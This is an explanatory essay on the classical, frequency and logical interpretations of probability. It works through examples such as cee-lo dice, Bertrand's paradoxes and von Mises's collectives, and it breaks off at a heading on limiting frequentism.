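# Classical, frequency and subjective probability, and whether a learning system's output is its belief

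## What an interpretation of probability has to do

A probability is a number from 0 to 1 that expresses how likely something is. Weather forecasters, insurers, physicists and gamblers all calculate with these numbers in the same way, but they do not agree on what the numbers measure. An interpretation of probability is an account of what they measure, and three are standard. On the classical interpretation, an event's probability is the share of equally possible cases in which it happens. On the frequency interpretation, it is how often the event happens. On the subjective interpretation, it is somebody's degree of belief that the event will happen.

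A single event in a dice game can have a different probability under the classical, frequency and subjective interpretations. Asai (2022), in *Dr. Neurosymbolic*, a memo on statistics for computer scientists, uses the game of cee-lo, in which throwing a certain face three times in a row wins at once. Three throws of a fair die have 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 possible outcomes, one of which is the winning triple, so the classical probability of a win is 1/216. Suppose a player has thrown the die 1,200 times over 400 rounds and has won twice. The frequency of wins is 1/200. The same player, an optimist, feels almost certain of winning the next round and puts the subjective probability at 0.999. Asai calls this wishful thinking but still adopts the belief interpretation and applies it to the output of machine-learning systems.

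The figure 1/216 is the share of possible results that are wins, which the player can work out without throwing a die. The figure 1/200 is the share of past rounds this player has won, which can be found only from a record of throws. The figure 0.999 is how sure the player is about the next round, which we can learn by asking or by watching what the player will stake. All three can be correct at once. The first two hardly differ, since 1/216 of 400 rounds is 1.85 and the nearest possible number of wins is two. The third correctly describes the player's confidence. If that confidence is wrong, it is because confidence ought to depend on something outside the player's head, such as the shape of the die or the record of past rounds. A large part of an interpretation's job is to explain why it ought to.

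### The mathematics that all sides share

Kolmogorov (1950), in *Foundations of the Theory of Probability*, the English translation of a German monograph of 1933, gave the theory its standard form. It begins with the set of all possible outcomes, written Ω. For one throw of a die, Ω = {1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6}. An event is a set of outcomes, so that "even" is {2, 4, 6}. A function P gives every event a number, and for a finite set of outcomes the numbers have to obey three axioms:

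1. Non-negativity: P(A) ≥ 0 for every event A.
2. Normalisation: P(Ω) = 1. The event that contains every possible outcome has probability 1.
3. Additivity: P(A ∪ B) = P(A) + P(B) whenever A and B have no outcome in common. The probability that one or the other happens is the sum of the two.

If each face of a die has probability 1/6, additivity gives P(even) = 3/6. When two events overlap, the probability of their shared outcomes must be subtracted once, because adding the two probabilities counts those outcomes twice. "Odd" and "less than 4" share the faces 1 and 3, so the probability of one or the other is 3/6 + 3/6 − 2/6 = 4/6. A probability distribution assigns every possible outcome a non-negative number, and these numbers sum to 1. When there are finitely many outcomes, any such assignment satisfies the axioms. For infinite sets, Kolmogorov strengthened the third axiom to cover infinite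 sequences of non-overlapping events. Philosophers still argue over this stronger rule, called countable additivity.

Conditional probability is the probability of one thing given another:

P(A | B) = P(A ∩ B) / P(B), provided that P(B) > 0.

Here A ∩ B is the event that A and B both happen. The formula discards every outcome outside B and rescales the probabilities of the rest so that they sum to 1. The probability that a die shows 1, given that it shows an odd number, is (1/6) ÷ (3/6) = 1/3. In cee-lo, if a player's first two throws have come up right, the probability of completing the triple is (1/216) ÷ (1/36) = 1/6.

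Bayes' theorem follows in two lines. Take a hypothesis H and some evidence E. The definition of conditional probability makes P(H ∩ E) equal to P(E) × P(H | E), and it also makes it equal to P(H) × P(E | H). Set the two products equal, divide by P(E), and the result is

P(H | E) = P(H) × P(E | H) / P(E).

Suppose a box holds 100 dice, of which 99 are fair and one has a six on every face. Somebody draws a die without looking, throws it three times and gets three sixes. Let H be the hypothesis that it is the trick die, and let E be the three sixes. Then P(H) is 1/100, and P(E | H) is 1 because the trick die always lands on six. A fair die gives three sixes with probability 1/216, so P(E) is 1/100 × 1 + 99/100 × 1/216, or about 0.0146. The three throws therefore raise the probability of H from 0.01 to P(H | E) = 0.01 / 0.0146, or about 0.69.

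Every step in that calculation derived probabilities from other probabilities, so it needed some to start with. The 1/100 came from counting dice and the 1/216 from counting faces, and the axioms supplied neither. As the philosopher Alan Hájek notes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002, revised 2023), the axioms fix only two values, 1 for the set of all outcomes and 0 for the empty set. A distribution that gives the six 1/2 and every other face 1/10 satisfies them as well as the fair one does. So do all three of the cee-lo numbers, provided that the probability of not winning is the remainder (215/216, 199/200 or 0.001). The optimist has therefore broken no rule of the calculus. In the encyclopedia's *Notes to Interpretations of Probability*, Hájek compares this with deductive logic, which establishes that it is either raining or not raining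 but not which of the two is true.

Kolmogorov set out to develop probability from axioms alone, as mathematicians develop geometry, and he remarked that any such theory has an unlimited number of concrete interpretations, some of which have nothing to do with chance. For example, the slices of a cake satisfy the axioms when each is measured by its share of the weight. Each share is non-negative, the whole cake has a share of 1, and the shares of separate slices add up. Kolmogorov included a short section on how the theory applies to experiments, in which a probability is close to the ratio of occurrences to trials when there are many trials, but he told readers interested only in the mathematics that they could skip it.

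Some people stop there as a matter of principle. *Nonequilibrium Statistical Mechanics* (2026), a physics text, describes a formalist position on which probability is only notation inside an axiomatic structure. A formalist can prove every theorem in the subject, but formalism gives the cee-lo player no way to choose which of the three numbers to bet with.

### Salmon's three tests

An interpretation of probability must do more than satisfy the axioms, because the shares of a sliced cake satisfy them too. The usual list of further requirements comes from the philosopher of science Wesley Salmon, whose *The Foundations of Scientific Inference* (1967) named them admissibility, ascertainability and applicability. Salmon's greatest influence was his dissertation supervisor, Hans Reichenbach, who championed the frequency interpretation, but Salmon meant the tests to apply to every interpretation.

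An interpretation is admissible if the meaning it gives to P makes the axioms true. Relative frequencies in a record of past die throws meet this test. They are never negative, the event "some face comes up" has a frequency of 1 because it occurs on every throw, and the frequencies of two events that never occur together add up. Hájek thinks that philosophers should not take the test too seriously. Several of the leading interpretations violate countable additivity, and nobody rejects them for it. Mathematicians and philosophers have also proposed other axioms, so an interpretation can be admissible under one set and not under another.

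Salmon's own axioms are inconsistent, as Hájek shows in his notes to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry. One axiom gives B a probability of 1, given A, whenever everything in A is also in B. Since the empty class is part of every class, X and not-X both have probability 1 given the empty class, and by additivity "X or not-X" has probability 2. Requiring A to be non-empty removes the contradiction. This small change doesn't affect Salmon's verdicts on the interpretations under the other two tests, which Hájek considers the interesting ones.

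Ascertainability requires a method for finding out, at least in principle, what the probabilities are. How much "in principle" allows is unclear. People can count the faces of a die or tally 400 rounds, but nobody can finish tallying an endless series. A degree of belief is harder to determine than either count, since people are often vague about how confident they are.

Applicability matters most. Salmon explained it with a saying of the eighteenth-century bishop Joseph Butler, "Probability is the very guide of life". Length and weight are admissible once rescaled to a total of 1, and anyone can measure them, so only applicability excludes them as interpretations of probability. It also excludes a function that gives every true statement 1 and every false statement 0, which obeys the axioms but leaves no room for degrees of uncertainty. In his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, Hájek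 divides Butler's phrase into several more specific demands and does not insist that one interpretation meet them all.

An interpretation should connect probabilities with frequencies in a way that explains why more probable events generally happen more often. It should also connect probabilities with rational belief. Someone who knows that one event is more probable than another should be more confident that it will happen. A cee-lo player who accepts that the probability of winning is 1/216 but remains 99.9% sure of winning has not let the probability guide their confidence.

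Bets show how probabilities bear on decisions. Suppose a winning round pays $100 and a player values a ticket at the prize multiplied by the probability of winning. The ticket is worth 46 cents at 1/216, 50 cents at 1/200 and $99.90 at 0.999. If the optimist had paid $99 for a ticket in each of those 400 rounds, the tickets would have cost $39,600 and the two wins would have brought in $200. Höltgen (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, proves that if the forecasts for a set of events that matter equally to someone add up to the number that occur, the total payoff that person expects equals the total they get. Four hundred forecasts of 1/200 add up to 2, the number of wins, while four hundred forecasts of 0.999 add up to 399.6. The forecast of 1/200 fits perfectly because it was calculated from those same rounds, but a player needs a number before the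 first throw.

An interpretation should also make sense of how scientists use probability. Physicists hold that a radium atom has a probability of roughly 0.0004 of decaying within a year, and they treat this as a fact about radium. Hájek gives extra credit to an interpretation that also helps explain what separates good from bad ampliative inferences, meaning those whose conclusions go beyond their premises. For example, people infer that the next emerald will be green because every emerald observed so far has been green, though logic doesn't rule out a blue one.

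The demands conflict. *Choosing Among Interpretations of Probability* (2013) points out that the connection between probability and long-run frequency is itself only probable, since highly probable things sometimes fail to happen. The connection becomes certain only if we define probability as a frequency. But then probability no longer applies to a single case, and the player has to bet on a single case, the round about to begin.

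Philosophers disagree about whether any single interpretation could satisfy the whole list. Humphreys (1998), in *Probability, interpretations of*, holds that there are several distinct concepts of probability and that none covers every legitimate use, from the prospects of a football team to the decay of an atom. He even doubts that they all obey the same calculus. Vervoort (2026), in *A unified interpretation of probability*, defends a single account based on frequencies, arguing that scientists always check a probability by measuring a frequency. He limits this account to natural science, so it doesn't cover everyday talk about what a person will probably do. Höltgen also defends a single account, in which every probability is the output of some method of prediction, and argues point by point that it satisfies the list from Salmon and Hájek.

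### Interpretations and schools of statistics

The frequentist and Bayesian schools of statistics have names that sound like interpretations of probability, but they disagree about method. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Statistics* describes statistics as developing methods for evaluating hypotheses using data. For example, if a player wins two of 400 rounds and nobody can be sure the die is fair, a statistician wants to know what to conclude about the player's long-run rate of winning.

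A frequentist chooses a procedure for its reliability over imagined repetitions. For two wins in 400 rounds, one standard procedure gives an interval for the win rate from about 0.0006 to 0.018, with "95% confidence". The 95% describes the procedure. If we applied it to many series of 400 rounds, at least 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate. A Bayesian starts with a probability distribution over the unknown rate, called the prior, and uses Bayes' theorem to update it with the data, which gives the posterior. With a prior that treats all rates from 0 to 1 alike, the same data give a 95% probability that the rate lies between about 0.0015 and 0.018. The upper ends of the two intervals match to within rounding. *Four Fundamental Questions in Probability Theory and Statistics* (2019) notes that methods from the two schools sometimes produce the same number.

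Neither frequentist nor Bayesian methods require a particular interpretation of probability, though frequentist methods are commonly paired with the frequency interpretation and Bayesian methods with the subjective one. *The Bayesian Way* (2025) pairs them this way and attributes the difference between the schools to what each takes probability to mean. But the calculation with the box of dice used Bayes' theorem, and its prior, 1/100, was a proportion of dice that involved nobody's opinion. *Decision Making in Drug Development via Inference on Power* (2020) rejects reading priors as beliefs, arguing that a belief is unfalsifiable, and treats a prior as a modelling assumption with a purely frequentist meaning. Someone who thinks that all probabilities are degrees of belief can also run a frequentist test and let the result change their mind.

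Asai's memo uses "Bayesian" first as another name for the belief interpretation, and shortly afterwards as a label for any model that fixes a single prior distribution for one of its variables. A programmer can build such a model without any view on what its probabilities mean.

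## The classical interpretation: equally possible cases

The classical interpretation is the oldest of the three, and it came out of the study of gambling. The mathematician Abraham de Moivre had the core of it in 1718, when he divided the number of chances by which an event may happen by the number of chances by which it may happen or fail. The best-known version is a century younger. Laplace (1902), in *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities*, the English translation of a French essay of 1814, reduces all events of the same kind to a certain number of equally possible cases and then counts:

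probability of an event = number of favourable cases ÷ number of possible cases.

For Laplace, cases are equally possible when we are "equally undecided about" whether they will occur. He believed that every event has a cause, and that a mind knowing every force in nature and the position of every object would be uncertain about nothing. A probability therefore depends partly on what someone knows and partly on what they do not know. Laplace imagines three urns, A, B and C, one holding only black balls and the other two only white. The contents of C stay the same, but the probability of drawing a black ball from it varies with a person's knowledge. Someone who has no idea which urn holds the black balls faces three equally possible cases, so the probability is 1/3. Someone who knows that A holds white balls faces two, so the probability is 1/2. Someone who knows that A and B both hold white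 balls is certain of drawing a black one.

### Where counting works

The 1/216 for a winning triple in cee-lo came from a count of this kind. The probability of two aces with two dice is 1/36, because each face of one die can combine with each face of the other, and one of these 36 cases is the double ace. Of the 2,598,960 possible five-card poker hands, 624 contain four cards of the same rank, so a player should expect four of a kind about once in 4,165 deals. The physicist Edwin Jaynes (1973) observes in *The Well-Posed Problem* that people risk money on such figures, although the figures rest on the intuitive judgement that all deals are equally likely. If a prize is behind one of three doors and a contestant has no hint about which, the probability of picking the right door is 1/3.

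In these examples we could swap the alternatives without changing anything that bears on the result. A well-made die has the same shape and balance whichever face carries the six spots. After a good shuffle, nobody has any information about where any card is, and the contestant has heard nothing that distinguishes one door from the other two.

Laplace asks for the probability of at least one head in two throws of a coin. Three of the four possible cases (heads-heads, heads-tails, tails-heads and tails-tails) are favourable, so the answer is 3/4. The eighteenth-century mathematician Jean d'Alembert reasoned that the game ends if the first throw is heads, so he counted only three cases (heads, tails then heads, and tails twice) and arrived at 2/3. Laplace replied that these cases are not equally possible, because the first has probability 1/2 and the others 1/4 each. He is right about coins,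 but his correction relies on probability, which he had set out to define.

### Circularity and the principle of indifference

Poincaré raises the same problem with two dice in *The Calculus of Probabilities*, a chapter of his *Science and Hypothesis* (1902). At least one six turns up in 11 of the 36 cases, which gives a probability of 0.31. But if we ignore which die is which, "a one and a two" is a single case. There are then 21 cases, six of which include a six, and the probability becomes 6/21, or 0.29. The definition gives no reason to prefer 36 cases to 21 unless we add that the cases must be equally probable, and then, Poincaré complains, we "define the probable by the probable".

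Laplace's phrase "equally undecided" does not obviously help explain "equally possible". Hájek asks in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy what being equally undecided about several cases could be, other than giving them equal probabilities.

The usual way to avoid this circularity is a rule that had long been known as "non-sufficient reason" when the economist John Maynard Keynes (1921) renamed it the principle of indifference in *A Treatise on Probability*. In his version, if we know of no reason to expect one of several alternatives rather than another, then they are equally probable relative to what we know. The word "probable" appears only in the conclusion, so the rule is not circular if people can recognise that they have no reason to prefer an alternative without first judging how probable it is.

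Keynes himself doubted that they can always do so. Suppose an urn contains black and white balls. We treat the difference in colour as no reason to expect one rather than the other. But if we were drawing with a magnet, and knew that the black balls were iron and the white ones tin, colour would matter a great deal. Before we apply the principle, we must therefore have judged that certain known differences are irrelevant, meaning that knowing about them leaves the probability unchanged. Keynes accepted this. He thought that people recognise some relations of probability directly, much as they recognise that a conclusion follows from a premise, and that the principle extends those judgements to further cases. On his account the principle is useful, but it can't define probability in terms of something else.

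Keynes also showed that the rule, as it stands, contradicts itself. Suppose we know nothing about the colour of a book. The rule gives a probability of 1/2 to each of the alternatives "the book is red" and "the book is not red". The same reasoning gives 1/2 to "black" and 1/2 to "blue", so three mutually exclusive colours have a total probability of 3/2. Or suppose we know nothing about the size or population of any country. A man is then as likely to live in Great Britain as in France, and as likely to live in Ireland as in France, which makes him twice as likely to live in the British Isles as in France. But applying the rule directly to the British Isles and France makes the two equally likely.

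His remedy was to forbid the principle wherever we know that an alternative splits into smaller ones of the same form. "Not red" splits into black, blue and the rest, and "the British Isles" splits into Great Britain and Ireland. The ban also resolves the gambling examples. D'Alembert's "heads at once" splits into heads-heads and heads-tails, and "a one and a two" splits according to which die shows the one. The restricted rule is workable for people who already know what the smallest alternatives are.

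### The biased coin

If a coin lands heads with probability 0.6, Laplace's formula requires a set of equally possible cases, six in ten of them heads. Hájek asks what these cases could be. The coin has only two sides, and although we could invent an urn with six black balls and four white ones, we would choose those numbers only because we already knew the probability. The definition also has no place for evidence that the coin is biased, because however often it lands heads, the possible outcomes of the next throw are still heads and tails.

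Laplace allowed for cases that are not equally possible. His second principle is that we should then determine "their respective possibilities" and add up those of the favourable cases, a step he described as one of the most delicate in the theory. Counting cannot supply these weights, so they have to come from somewhere else. Laplace's separate rule for learning from repeated occurrences, the rule of succession, belongs with the theory of how beliefs change. Counting also cannot produce a probability of 1/√2, because no ratio of whole numbers equals it, and physicists need irrational values of this sort in quantum mechanics.

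The principle of indifference works better when we know that a coin is biased but not which way. For one throw, we have no more reason to expect heads than tails, so heads has probability 1/2. For two throws, Laplace's four cases are no longer equally probable. If the favoured side has probability 0.6, the two throws match with probability 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52, whichever side it is. Since we have no more reason to expect a bias towards heads than towards tails, heads-heads and tails-tails get 0.26 each, and the mixed sequences get 0.24 each. The principle therefore gives the right answer here when applied to the direction of bias, but not when applied to the four sequences.

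### The cube factory

The most damaging objection is that the same event can have different probabilities depending on how we describe it. Joseph Bertrand raised it in his *Calcul des probabilités* of 1889, and Futility Closet's *Bertrand's Paradox* (2017) prints the passage in English. If we choose a number at random between 0 and 100, the probability that it exceeds 50 seems to be 1/2. But the number exceeds 50 exactly when its square exceeds 2,500. The square lies between 0 and 10,000, and three quarters of that range is above 2,500, so the probability also seems to be 3/4.

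Bas van Fraassen (1989) gives a version with solid objects in his chapter *Indifference*. A factory makes iron cubes with edges up to 2 cm long, and we know nothing else about it. What is the probability that a cube has an edge shorter than 1 cm? The edge is shorter than 1 cm exactly when each face has an area below 1 cm², and exactly when the volume is below 1 cm³. We can apply the principle of indifference to edge length, face area or volume by giving equal probability to equal intervals of the chosen quantity.

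| Quantity | Whole range | Part of the range inside the event | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edge length | 0 to 2 cm | 0 to 1 cm | 1/2 |
| Area of a face | 0 to 4 cm² | 0 to 1 cm² | 1/4 |
| Volume | 0 to 8 cm³ | 0 to 1 cm³ | 1/8 |

The favourable cubes are the same in every row. The answers differ because squaring and cubing stretch the upper part of the range more than the lower part. If lengths are evenly spread, half the cubes have face areas in the lowest quarter of the range of areas, but if areas are evenly spread, only a quarter of the cubes have edges in the lower half of the range of lengths. We could also spread any other positive power of the edge evenly, and by choosing the power we can obtain any probability between 0 and 1.

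Keynes's ban on divisible alternatives removes the contradiction. Every interval of lengths can be divided into smaller intervals, so the ban excludes them all. But this also leaves us with no probability for the cubes.

### Jaynes and equivalent problems

Jaynes thought people should apply the principle of indifference to problems instead of events, because intuition is an unreliable guide to which events are equally possible. He required that we assign the same probabilities in any two problems where we have the same knowledge.

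Jaynes tried it on another of Bertrand's puzzles. If we draw a straight line at random across a circle, what is the probability that the part inside the circle, the chord, is longer than the side of an equilateral triangle whose corners lie on the circle? The answer is 1/2 if we spread the chord's distance from the centre evenly, 1/3 if we spread its endpoints evenly around the circumference, and 1/4 if we spread its midpoint evenly over the area. Bertrand concluded that the question was badly posed. Jaynes noticed that it specifies neither the size of the circle nor its exact position. If the question has a definite answer, that answer must stay the same when we shrink the circle or move it slightly. The answer 1/3 fails because lines that meet one circle at evenly spread endpoints do not meet a smaller circle inside it that way. The answer 1/4 fails because lines whose midpoints are evenly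 spread over one circle do not have evenly spread midpoints in a circle moved slightly to one side. Of the three answers, only 1/2 stays the same under both changes.

Jaynes then tested the result with a colleague, Charles Tyler. They tossed broom straws from a standing position onto a circle five inches across, and the chord lengths in 128 successful tosses agreed closely with the prediction. Jaynes explains the agreement by arguing that a person who can't reliably hit the circle can't produce one pattern of chords on it and another on a neighbouring circle. He grants that a precise machine could produce any pattern. The experiment therefore confirms a prediction about imprecise throwing, but it doesn't prove that reason alone fixes the probabilities.

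The same method partly solves the cube factory problem. The choice between centimetres and inches should not matter. Van Fraassen explains that only one kind of distribution is unaffected by a change of unit, the kind that gives equal probability to equal ratios of length, so that the interval from 1 to 2 cm gets as much as the interval from 2 to 4 cm. It does not work for ranges that start at zero, so let the edges lie between 1 and 3 cm. The probability that an edge is under 2 cm is then log 2 / log 3, or 0.631. The areas of the faces then range from 1 to 9 cm², and the probability that a face is under 4 cm² is log 4 / log 9, which is also 0.631.

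The ratio rule gives inconsistent answers for a glass containing 10 cc of wine and water, with at least 1 cc of each. The probability that at least 5 cc is water is 0.267 if we apply the rule to the amount of water, but 0.5 if we apply it to the proportion of wine to water. The rule is inconsistent even when applied only to amounts. It also gives a probability of 0.267 that at least 5 cc is wine, but one of the liquids must make up at least half the glass, so the two probabilities should add up to at least 1, not 0.534. Jaynes had already conceded that he did not see how to solve the wine-and-water problem. He suspected that its wording leaves so much open that no distribution could satisfy every symmetry at once.

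Shackel, in *Bertrand's Paradox and the principle of indifference*, argues that there are only two strategies for dealing with such puzzles. One is to distinguish several problems described by the same words, and the other, which Jaynes follows, is to find a single well-posed problem. Van Fraassen objects to the first strategy because, if somebody has to tell us which quantity to treat as uniformly distributed, we no longer need the principle, which was supposed to provide that information.

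### Maximum entropy

Jaynes also championed a more general rule, which covers cases where we know something but not enough to fix every probability. The entropy of a distribution p₁, p₂, … is

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ,

and it is larger the more widely the probability is spread. The rule of maximum entropy is to choose, from all the distributions that fit what we know, the one with the largest H.

Suppose a machine pays out 1, 2 or 3 tokens at a time. If we know nothing else, entropy is greatest when each payout has probability 1/3, with H = 1.10 (using natural logarithms), which gives equal cases again. Now suppose we learn that the average payout is 2.5. Many distributions have that average, including 0, 0.5 and 0.5, with an entropy of 0.69, and 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, with an entropy of 0.898. The maximum entropy is 0.901, at about 0.116, 0.268 and 0.616. The argument for choosing this distribution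 is that any more concentrated one would include information we don't have. This partly answers the biased-coin objection, since unequal probabilities now follow from a rule, but the average itself still has to come from experience.

Maximizing entropy also has limits. No flat distribution exists over all the whole numbers, because the total would be infinite if each number had the same positive probability and zero if each had probability zero. We have to add a constraint, and Hájek notes that there is no general theory of which one. With the cubes, we must cut the range into cells before we can compute an entropy, and cells of equal length give a probability of 1/2 while cells of equal area give 1/4.

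### Ignorance and experience

Critics object that the principle of indifference extracts information from ignorance. Its defenders reply that equal probabilities are the honest way to represent ignorance, because unequal ones would imply that we know something. In a 1973 passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, Terrence Fine objected that someone truly ignorant of a set of alternatives is also ignorant of their combinations and subdivisions, yet the principle gives different probabilities when we apply it to those. The cube factory supports his objection, because giving equal probability to equal ranges of length means holding that a face under 1 cm² is as likely as one between 1 and 4 cm², which is a substantial opinion about a factory we know nothing about. Some critics conclude that a person in complete ignorance should hold a range of probabilities, perhaps everything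 from 0 to 1, or no probability at all.

The principle of indifference is easier to defend if it is claimed to hold only in some cases. Nobody seriously worries that redescribing the three doors will change the answer of 1/3, and Hájek suggests that Bertrand's puzzles may show only that we should not overstate how far the principle applies. But it is difficult to say in advance where it applies. Schwarz, in *Simplicity and indifference*, takes the principle to give equal probability to alternatives that are similar in a certain respect, and says that the tricky part is explaining which respect counts.

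In physics, experiment has settled that question, and the answer depends on the kind of particle. Two particles that can each be in a left or a right state have four equally possible arrangements under Maxwell-Boltzmann statistics, which treats the particles as distinct, as with two coins. Bose-Einstein statistics counts only how many particles are in each state, which leaves three. Fermi-Dirac statistics does the same but forbids two particles to share a state, which leaves one.

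| Way of counting | Both left | One in each | Both right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maxwell-Boltzmann | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Bose-Einstein | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Fermi-Dirac | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Photons follow the Bose-Einstein count and electrons the Fermi-Dirac count. The Maxwell-Boltzmann count seems the most natural of the three and is an excellent approximation for ordinary gases, but no known particles follow it exactly. Poincaré's way of counting "a one and a two" and "a two and a one" as a single case gives the wrong odds for dice, while the same kind of counting gives the right odds for photons, a difference nobody could have worked out from the meaning of "possible" alone.

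Van Fraassen accepts that symmetry arguments sometimes predict well. Suppose we drop a needle on a floor ruled with parallel lines two needle-lengths apart, and assume that its angle and the distance from its center to the nearest line are uniformly distributed. The probability that it crosses a line is then 1/π, about 0.318. People have done the experiment many times, and the results agree very closely with this value. He attributes the success to luck, since nature happens to fit the model's assumptions.

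### Logical probability

Some philosophers kept the classical idea that we can find probabilities by examining the possibilities, but did not require the cases to be equally possible. On the logical interpretation, a probability measures how strongly evidence logically supports a hypothesis. The support is full when the evidence deductively proves the hypothesis, and partial otherwise. Keynes held a view of this kind, but did not think that every degree of support has a number.

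The philosopher Rudolf Carnap worked out this approach in the most detail, from 1950 on. Three balls, each either black or not, have eight possible complete descriptions. If all eight are equally probable, the probability that the third ball is black stays at 1/2 even after we find that the first is black. Carnap instead gave equal probability to the four possible totals (no black balls, one, two or three) and divided each share equally among the descriptions with that total. "All black" then gets 1/4, and each of the three descriptions with two black balls gets 1/12. The probability that the first and third are both black is 1/4 + 1/12 = 1/3, and the probability that the first is black is 1/2. If the first ball is black, the probability that the third is black is therefore (1/3)/(1/2) = 2/3, so this assignment allows people to learn from experience.

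Keynes had considered the same choice for an urn and decided it the other way. He argued that a half-and-half mixture can arise in more ways than an extreme one, so only the individual arrangements, not the totals, may count as equally possible.

Carnap defended his assignment as simple and natural, but he later replaced it with a whole family. If an individual can be of k kinds, and sⱼ of the first s individuals were of kind j, then the probability that the next one is of kind j is

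(sⱼ + λ/k) / (s + λ),

where λ is a positive number that sets how slowly we learn. Suppose ten throws of a die have produced four sixes. With λ = 6, the probability of a six on the next throw is 5/16, or 0.31. With λ = 60 it is 14/70, or 0.20, much closer to the classical 1/6. Logic gives us no reason to choose 6 over 60, and critics take this as a sign that these probabilities are not logical at all. The values also depend on the language in which we describe the individuals, and scientists change their language as they make discoveries.

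The mathematician and philosopher Frank Ramsey had attacked the basis of the project in *Truth and Probability* (1926), before Carnap began. He discussed Keynes's theory before setting out his own because so many readers accepted Keynes's. Keynes believed that we perceive at least some relations of probability directly. Ramsey replied that he could not perceive them, and that the people who claimed to do so disagreed about what they were. The disagreement between Keynes and Carnap over the same few balls is a later example.

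## The frequency interpretation: how often things happen

On the frequency interpretation, a probability is a fact about what happens when people draw balls, and they find it by recording the results. Keynes and Carnap could disagree about the balls because their approaches didn't require drawing any.

In the simplest version, finite frequentism, the probability of an attribute within a group, called the reference class, is the share of the group's members that actually have it. The Victorian logician John Venn took this view when discussing the proportion of boys among births, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes his conclusion that "probability is nothing but that proportion". Venn counted the cases that occurred, rather than the possible cases Laplace counted. On Venn's view, the cee-lo player with two wins in 400 rounds has a 1/200 probability of winning, and had no probability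 of winning before the first round.

Many frequentists have wanted a probability that doesn't change with every round, and frequencies do tend to settle as a record grows. Hubert (2020), in *Reviving Frequentism*, cites John Kerrich, who tossed a coin 10,000 times and got 5,067 heads (a frequency of 0.5067), and an unsourced report that the statistician Karl Pearson got 12,012 heads in 24,000 tosses (0.5005). Limiting frequentism identifies the probability with the limit, the value that the frequency would approach if the trials went on forever. A number p is the limit if, however small a margin we choose, the frequency eventually comes within that margin of p and stays there. Venn, Reichenbach and the mathematician Richard von Mises all adopted versions of this idea. It is also called hypothetical frequentism, since nobody can toss a coin forever.

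### Collectives

Von Mises worked out the limiting version most carefully. A 1940 address by von Mises, in *On the Foundations of Probability and Statistics*, compares the theory of probability with the mathematical theory of electricity, since both use mathematics to describe things that people observe. Its subject is mass phenomena and repetitive events, such as games of chance and deaths in a large population. The model for them is an infinite sequence of results, which von Mises called a collective. It has to meet two conditions:

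1. Convergence: the frequency of every possible result has a limit.
2. Randomness: each limit stays the same in any infinite subsequence that we select by a rule, provided that the rule decides whether to include a trial from its position and the results before it, and never from its own result.

The probability of a result is then its limiting frequency in the collective. The sequence 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on satisfies convergence, with a limit of 1/2 for each digit, but it fails randomness because selecting every second place gives only ones. Casino games satisfy randomness, as far as anyone can tell. A gambler who bets only after three losses in a row wins about as often as one who bets every time, and von Mises took this practical impossibility of a gambling system as his evidence for the second condition.

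The selection rule has to be limited because otherwise we could select exactly the places where heads came up, and no interesting sequence would be random. Abraham Wald and Arthur Copeland proved that, for any list of selection rules and any set of probabilities, some sequences have those probabilities and keep them under every rule on the list. The logician Alonzo Church later made the idea of a rule precise by requiring that a computer could in principle carry it out. An endless run of heads also satisfies both conditions, although it doesn't look at all random.

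Randomness lets us calculate new probabilities from old ones. Suppose a player wins 60% of single games and plays sets of three, where winning a set takes at least two games. The player wins all three games in 0.6³ = 0.216 of the sets and exactly two in 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432, and so wins 0.648 of the sets. The multiplication is valid only if the player also wins 60% of the games that follow a win. In real play, people skip the third game when one side has won the first two, so the next set starts early and the same games fall into different sets. Von Mises used randomness to show that the frequency of won sets does not change. Anyone who assumes in Kolmogorov's calculus that the games are independent also gets 0.648, so von Mises went too far in thinking that no other approach could solve the problem. In his theory, randomness replaces the independence assumption and is a statement about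 sequences of games.

### Where frequencies work well

Two people with opposite hunches will get the same frequency from the same record of 400 rounds, and anyone who doubts the number can check the record.

Insurers rely on frequencies. In one group of insured men that von Mises discussed, the fraction who died in their forty-first year was 0.011. A company that insures 10,000 such men can expect about 110 deaths and set its premiums accordingly, without any opinion about which men will die. Physicists can rely on frequencies even more, because they deal with far more cases. A gram of radium contains about 2.7 × 10²¹ atoms, so a decay probability of 0.0004 a year means about 10¹⁸ decays a year, a rate that a laboratory can measure.

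Statisticians use frequencies to describe how reliable their methods are, such as the 95% of a confidence interval or the 5% rate at which a test wrongly rejects a true hypothesis. In each of these cases there are many similar trials, and the person using the probability cares about the total across them.

### Testing the finite version

Finite frequentism runs into problems when there are few trials. If a coin is never tossed, its probability of landing heads is undefined, although a coin that nobody measures still has a diameter. A coin tossed exactly once has a frequency of heads of either 0 or 1, so its probability must be 0 or 1 however evenly it is balanced. Any coin tossed an odd number of times is biased by definition, because the tosses cannot split equally. The cee-lo player's probability cannot be 1/216 after 400 rounds, because every frequency in 400 rounds is a multiple of 1/400.

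The problem remains even with many tosses. A fair coin tossed a million times has only about a 0.08% chance of landing heads exactly half the time, so if many people each tossed one a million times, a finite frequentist would have to call more than 99.9% of the coins biased. Kerrich's coin would have a probability of heads of exactly 0.5067, even though a fair coin tossed 10,000 times gives a count at least 67 away from 5,000 heads nearly one time in five. Treating a thousand tosses as a single experiment does not help, because that experiment has happened only once and its result would have a probability of 1, just as with a coin tossed once.

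Hájek (1996), in *“Mises redux” — Redux*, collected fifteen arguments against finite frequentism. Many of them rest on the difference between a quantity and a measurement of it. Nine heads in ten tosses can mislead us about a fair coin, just as a thermometer can be wrong about the temperature. A finite frequentist could answer that the coin has no probability apart from the record, so the record cannot mislead anybody. But then nobody could ask whether nine heads in ten was luck, which is the question statisticians developed their tests to answer.

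The definition also produces probabilities where there seem to be none. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hájek describes a group made up of himself, the Eiffel Tower, Mount Everest and the southernmost sandcastle on Santa Monica Beach. Two of the four are less than seven feet tall, but it would be odd to conclude that his probability of being less than seven feet tall is 1/2.

### Testing the limiting version

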